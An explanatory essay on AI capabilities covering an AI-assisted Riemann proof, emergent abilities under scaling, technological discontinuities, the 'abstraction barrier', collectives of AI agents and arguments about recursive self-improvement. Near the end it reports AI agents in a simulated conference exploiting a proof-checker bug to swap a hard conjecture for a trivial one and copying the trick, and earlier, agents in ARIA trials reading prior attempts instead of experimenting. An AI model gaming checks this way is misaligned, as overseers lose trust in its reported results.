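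There is much less evidence of ideas that people can't follow. HeadTopics reports that Claude helped combine existing mathematical methods, some of them outside Alpöge's own field. By 22 November, Rubinstein had published a draft explanation for other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This suggests that experts can at least begin to understand the proof, though they may not understand all of it.

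Today's AI systems learned from human mathematics, so we might expect them to use familiar ideas. Gamburd describes a test by the mathematician Peter Sarnak in which a machine without access to any existing theory would have to decide whether a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Sarnak expects it to fail. If it succeeded, its proof would be a much better place to look for concepts that people lack than a proof from today's systems. Similarly, AlphaZero is a better place to look for new chess ideas than a program trained on human games.

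Humans also write proofs that almost nobody can follow. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check an argument because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* says they confirmed it after half a year. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Experts still dispute it, and *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* mentions discussions about translating it into a formal language such as Lean. A formal check could settle whether the proof is correct, but it wouldn't by itself teach anyone his theory. Few people would conclude from these cases that Scholze or Mochizuki has a higher kind of mind.

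### How long should we wait?

Mathematicians can take years to understand even a correct proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and others took about three years to work through the details. The Riemann proof was only weeks old at the end of 2026, so it would be surprising if anyone fully understood it by then, whatever made it difficult.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the Riemann proof contains an idea beyond human reach. If experts are still confused after a month, her estimate shouldn't change, because a proof of that size would confuse them for a month either way. Now suppose that ten years of good teaching would certainly fail if the idea were beyond us, but would fail only one time in ten if the obstacles were bad writing and length. If experts still couldn't use the idea after those ten years, her estimate should rise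 to about 34%.

Before then, how experts succeed or fail should help distinguish the explanations. If bad writing is the main problem, a clearer version of about the same length should let specialists use the ideas within months. If length is the main problem, specialists should be able to understand any part they study and explain the overall plan, even if nobody has time to study every part. A shorter proof would help them a lot. If an idea is beyond human reach, specialists would still be unable to use it after someone isolated it from the rest of the proof and explained it as simply as possible.

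*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, discussed above, also asks whether it's possible to measure how far a machine's proof is from human-style arguments. Such a measure could help researchers find unfamiliar ideas. They could then repeat the AlphaZero experiment with mathematicians and a control group. Half would study an unfamiliar idea with human and machine teachers, while the others spent the same time on ordinary research. Both groups would then try new problems that the machine had solved with that idea. If the first group did no better, the researchers could try different teachers and more time. Repeated failure would be much better evidence of a gap in comprehension than a 17-million-line proof that nobody has had time to read.

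## Does adding computing power bring new kinds of ability or more of the same?

The AI systems behind those proofs were developed from language models that could barely add. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, in several sizes and tested them on adding three-digit numbers. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a version with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. OpenAI had built all three in much the same way, so greater size, and the computing power needed to train it, seemed to have produced an ability that the smaller versions lacked.

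### Sudden abilities

The AI researcher Jason Wei and colleagues discussed many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance stays close to random guessing until the models reach a certain scale, then climbs far above chance. Nobody would have predicted the climb from the small models alone. If abilities really appear like this, we can learn little from today's models about what much larger ones could do.

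Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, scores that give no credit for a nearly correct answer can jump while the probability a model assigns to each part of the correct answer rises smoothly. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

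| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The accuracy per step rises by 15 points each time, but the success rate hardly moves at first and then shoots up.

This might explain GPT-3's results. If each of an answer's three digits had the same independent chance of being right, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The model sizes were also unevenly spaced. The model with 13 billion parameters was about twice the size of the one with 6 billion, but the one with 175 billion was more than 13 times the size of the one with 13 billion. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a steep but continuous curve can look like a leap when researchers test only a few points on it.

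Smooth measures can mislead too. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, each correct equally often. One model always gives option A a probability of 100%, and another always gives every option 25%. If the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all four options, the first model averages 1.5 and the second averages 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks more capable, even though neither can tell right options from wrong ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a similar example to argue that a good measure must reflect that ability. It finds that, on such measures, some abilities still appear only after a model's average error in predicting text falls below a threshold.

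A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones. Then they improved on the hard questions while temporarily getting worse at the easy ones. For example, scores on the easy questions might go from 25% to 35%, back to 25% and then to 60%, while scores on the hard questions go from 25% to 15%, back to 25% and then to 40%. The average of the two would stay at 25% for three model sizes and then double. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict when the overall score would start to rise sharply, so at least some apparently sudden jumps can be predicted.

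Chance in training also affects which abilities a model gains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which small models learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. The researchers trained many copies of each size, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the copies split into one group that did well and another that did badly. Someone who trained a single model of each size might therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which copies they got. In this experiment, extra size gradually changed the odds of acquiring the ability, although any one copy either largely had it or largely lacked it.

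The dispute is mostly about whether abilities arrive suddenly and whether anyone can predict them. Even a smooth improvement can carry a model over a practical threshold. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps, and a computer can check the final answer. A model that gets 80% of steps right would need about five billion attempts, on average, to succeed once. With 95% accuracy, it would need about 170. The higher accuracy turns a task that is out of reach on almost any realistic budget into one that takes an afternoon. If a level jump is defined as a gain that puts tasks within practical reach, this gain would count as one for this task, even though only the accuracy of each step changed.

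### Ninety-five years early

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies improve suddenly in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it came. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

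The researchers examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the size of ships. In 20 of them, at least one advance came more than ten years earlier than the previous trend predicted. In 12, an advance came more than a century early and clearly broke with an established trend. Grace (2020) traces these larger jumps to ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally.

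The answer also depends on what one measures. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic put the speed of sending short messages between the continents about 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend. But the researchers found no jump of even ten years in telecommunications capacity, the amount of data a line carries multiplied by the distance. A new kind of technology may cause no such jump on the measure people care about. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment for syphilis, but it didn't put the decline in US deaths from the disease more than ten years ahead of the existing trend.

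The study also found no jump equal to ten years' progress in either of its two AI trends. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was accuracy at recognising images, which made no such jump in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main contest and persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. However, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet's.

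Chess and image recognition are narrow tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers many more tasks, using the benchmark stitching described earlier to put different tests on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve, which starts low, climbs as the model's ability passes the test's difficulty, and levels off near 100%. A score on one test can therefore rise sharply while the index rises steadily.

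Epoch reported in December 2025 that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. It has continued to rise at roughly that pace in 2026. This is a lasting increase in speed, but it falls far short of a ten-year jump, which would require one model to beat the old trend by about 80 points. GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, are only about 24 points apart.

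The index is a good measure of how fast models improve, but it is a poor way to detect new kinds of ability. If a new model could do one thing that no earlier model could, it would do better on a few tests and the average would barely change. And because people write the tests, an ability that nobody has thought of wouldn't affect the index at all.

### Old concepts in new combinations

People also wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", which would prevent systems trained mainly on human work from forming fundamentally new concepts, though they could still combine existing human ones in new ways. Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers, bases this on the philosophical claim that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because something that experiences the world has to turn it into symbols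 first. If he is right, AI's superhuman results may come entirely from speed and memory, and more computing power would bring more of the same.

The DeepMind report illustrates the barrier with a thought experiment in which engineers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but no person of that time could have done it either. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, with the help of telescopes and laboratories.

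Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a fairer test in February 2026. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. Nobody has done this with a model as large as today's best, but a few researchers have trained small models on old texts.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, says he then rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the model once produced the idea that light breaks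 up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's. But it failed most of the time, and usually imitated the language of old physics texts.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on English text published before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For instance, when shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest success, but nobody in 1930 had seen a computer program. Performance also improved slowly but steadily with model size.

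These failures are weak evidence of a barrier because the models are so small. Machina Mirabilis has 3.3 billion parameters, fewer than the version of GPT-3 that got 1% of its sums right. Talkie has 13 billion, the same as the version that got 8% right. Poor scans also hold such models back. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

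Success would also be hard to interpret, because modern facts leak into the training text through misdated documents and footnotes added later. Talkie, for example, had information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. If a model like this produced general relativity, sceptics would have good reason to search its training text for mentions of Einstein.

### Recall or judgement?

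An experiment with simulated planets avoids the problem of leaks. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model used a different law of gravity for each solar system instead of one for all of them, and that every one of these laws was wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* likens predicting to Kepler's description of how planets move, and explaining to Newton's account of why. The result fits the abstraction barrier well, though it comes from one specialised model.

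*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can recognise a conceptual advance. In 1905, Einstein kept equations that Hendrik Lorentz had already found but reinterpreted them without the invisible "aether" that Lorentz thought filled space. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of theories from this and four other episodes, two of them invented, and asked which theory in each pair reinterpreted the facts. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them with meaningless labels. It seems to have remembered who won rather than judged the ideas. But it was much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and it always got the Einstein case right, even without names.

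Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the obstacle is more fundamental. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that general relativity could not have come from induction, which finds general rules in many examples, or from deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, because the deductions start from them. Einstein needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of this step. His example is good evidence that science needs more than induction and deduction, but it doesn't show that language models are limited to those two.

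There is some evidence that AI systems can make conceptual progress. In May 2026, one disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes Mullainathan, whose planetary model had done so badly, as calling this real conceptual progress. He thinks the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that combining known facts can be creative, and that many human discoveries consist of this. On this view, we should ask whether the system's contribution changed what people can predict, explain or do.

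AlphaZero is another counterexample, at least to a broad version of the barrier. It had the rules of chess but no human games, and it still developed concepts unfamiliar to grandmasters. Genewein and colleagues could accept this, because their barrier applies to systems trained mainly on human work, and they suggest interactive learning as a way past it. But a chess program can test an idea millions of times a day, while testing a new concept in biology means checking predictions about living things and waiting for cells to grow, however fast the computer is.

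Testing matters because most bold guesses are wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats discoveries as a small frontier of conjectures with far more falsehoods beyond it. It argues that a model exploring this frontier can't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. So a model has to go beyond its training data to discover anything, and when it does, it will also produce many errors that somebody has to catch.

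Simulated worlds with invented laws may be the best place to look for new concepts, because no book contains the answers. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, is testing whether AI agents can work out the hidden rules of such worlds through experiments. In early trials, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so the researchers still had to prevent leaks.

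### A million ordinary minds

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if the abstraction barrier kept any single AI system from becoming more intelligent than a person, a large group of systems might outperform any human organisation. About 10,000 agents shared the work on the Navier–Stokes proof, for example.

Groups of AI agents could organise in ways people can't. A human manager can talk regularly to perhaps ten people, so an organisation of 10,000 workers needs about four layers of management, and information can get lost at every layer. An AI manager could communicate with all 10,000 directly. Agents could also specialise, as people do, though Genewein and colleagues say today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

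But copies of the same model may not make a good team. Suppose 101 reviewers vote on whether a proof is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer. Giving each copy different instructions might help, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together.

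A group could therefore be superintelligent by their standard, which compares it with tens of thousands of experts, without having any ideas beyond human reach. If its members can't form new concepts because they have learned only from human text, adding a million more might not help. Adding them would help more if they ran experiments and passed on what they found, much as people developed human concepts over many generations.

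### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead, through continued self-improvement, to AI++, a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

The argument depends partly on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers expects them to use an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Training a neural network is probably extendible, since engineers can use a larger network, more data or a better learning algorithm. Having children is not, because parents can't get a cleverer child by putting more effort into conception. Engineers would extend the method to create AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human.

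AI+ would also be better than any human at designing AI, so it could design better AI than people could. Chalmers assumes that greater intelligence increases the ability to design intelligent systems at least proportionally. Each machine could then design a successor that exceeds it by as large a proportion as it exceeded its own designer. After enough generations, this would produce AI++. Chalmers allows that war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could prevent this.

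The assumption of proportional returns greatly affects the result. The table shows the latest machine's intelligence, as a multiple of the starting level, under three assumptions about the gain in each generation. These multiples are meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on a scale that allows such comparisons.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
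| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (half as much each time) | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the gain halves each time, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting level. Chalmers considered this possibility but thought it unlikely, because small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average person's, yet he helped to invent the computer. But Turing also built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, which makes the example less convincing.

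The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research usually brings diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further advance takes more work. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Chollet makes a similar argument about science as a whole in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists, yet its progress has stayed roughly linear despite exponential growth in people and money.

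Whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure skill. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is increasing those odds exponentially. Someone who cares about winning might see no diminishing returns. Choosing a scale for scientific progress is even harder, so Chollet's claim that progress is linear is difficult to check.

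The evidence that research gets harder is stronger. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they point out that AI could make it much quicker to add researchers. Better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together increase the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold each year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, whereas training that many people would take years.

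Whether AI self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the AI workforce or the difficulty of the research. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and the amount they do each year is proportional to their ability. If doubling the total research ever done also doubles their ability, each doubling takes as long as the last. If their ability doubles only when total research quadruples, progress slows, with each doubling taking twice as long as the one before.

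Suppose that doubling the total research quadruples their ability. Each doubling of ability then takes only about 71% as long as the last. If the first took a year, ability would become infinite in less than three and a half years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, the source of the popular term. No real process can continue like that, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off long before it becomes infinite, though ability could still increase greatly before then.

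### Is AI speeding up AI research?

An AI system can contribute to this process without rewriting its own code, by producing proofs, programs and worked solutions for a later model to learn from, much as people learn from textbooks. AlphaZero improved this way without changing its basic design. It searched for good moves, learned from the results, and could then search more efficiently. Groups of agents might also improve by dividing up the work and using the time they save to specialise further.

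Genewein and colleagues say that AI systems already speed up AI research to some degree, for example by making programming faster. The overall gain can be small even when one part of the work gets much faster. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had sped up one important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Similarly, if programming takes a third of the time in a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only one and a half times as fast. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its research.

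In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering for a research project but used weak tests and didn't change course when their approach failed. If the strongest systems work similarly, researchers can use AI to try many more ideas, but they still have to decide which are worth trying. AI research also needs large experiments on expensive computers, and adding researchers doesn't make an individual experiment finish sooner.

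None of this shows whether returns will be proportional once AI does most of the research. Finding out would require measuring how much each AI system contributes to the next over several generations. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that there is no historical precedent to base a forecast on. A useful test would compare how fast research teams work with the newest AI system and with the previous one, given the same computing budget for experiments. If the speed-up keeps growing from one system to the next, that would support Chalmers, and if it shrinks despite better systems, that would support Thorstad and Chollet.

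Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If engineers had trained the next model on whatever the checker accepted, it might have become better at exploiting the bug but no better at mathematics.
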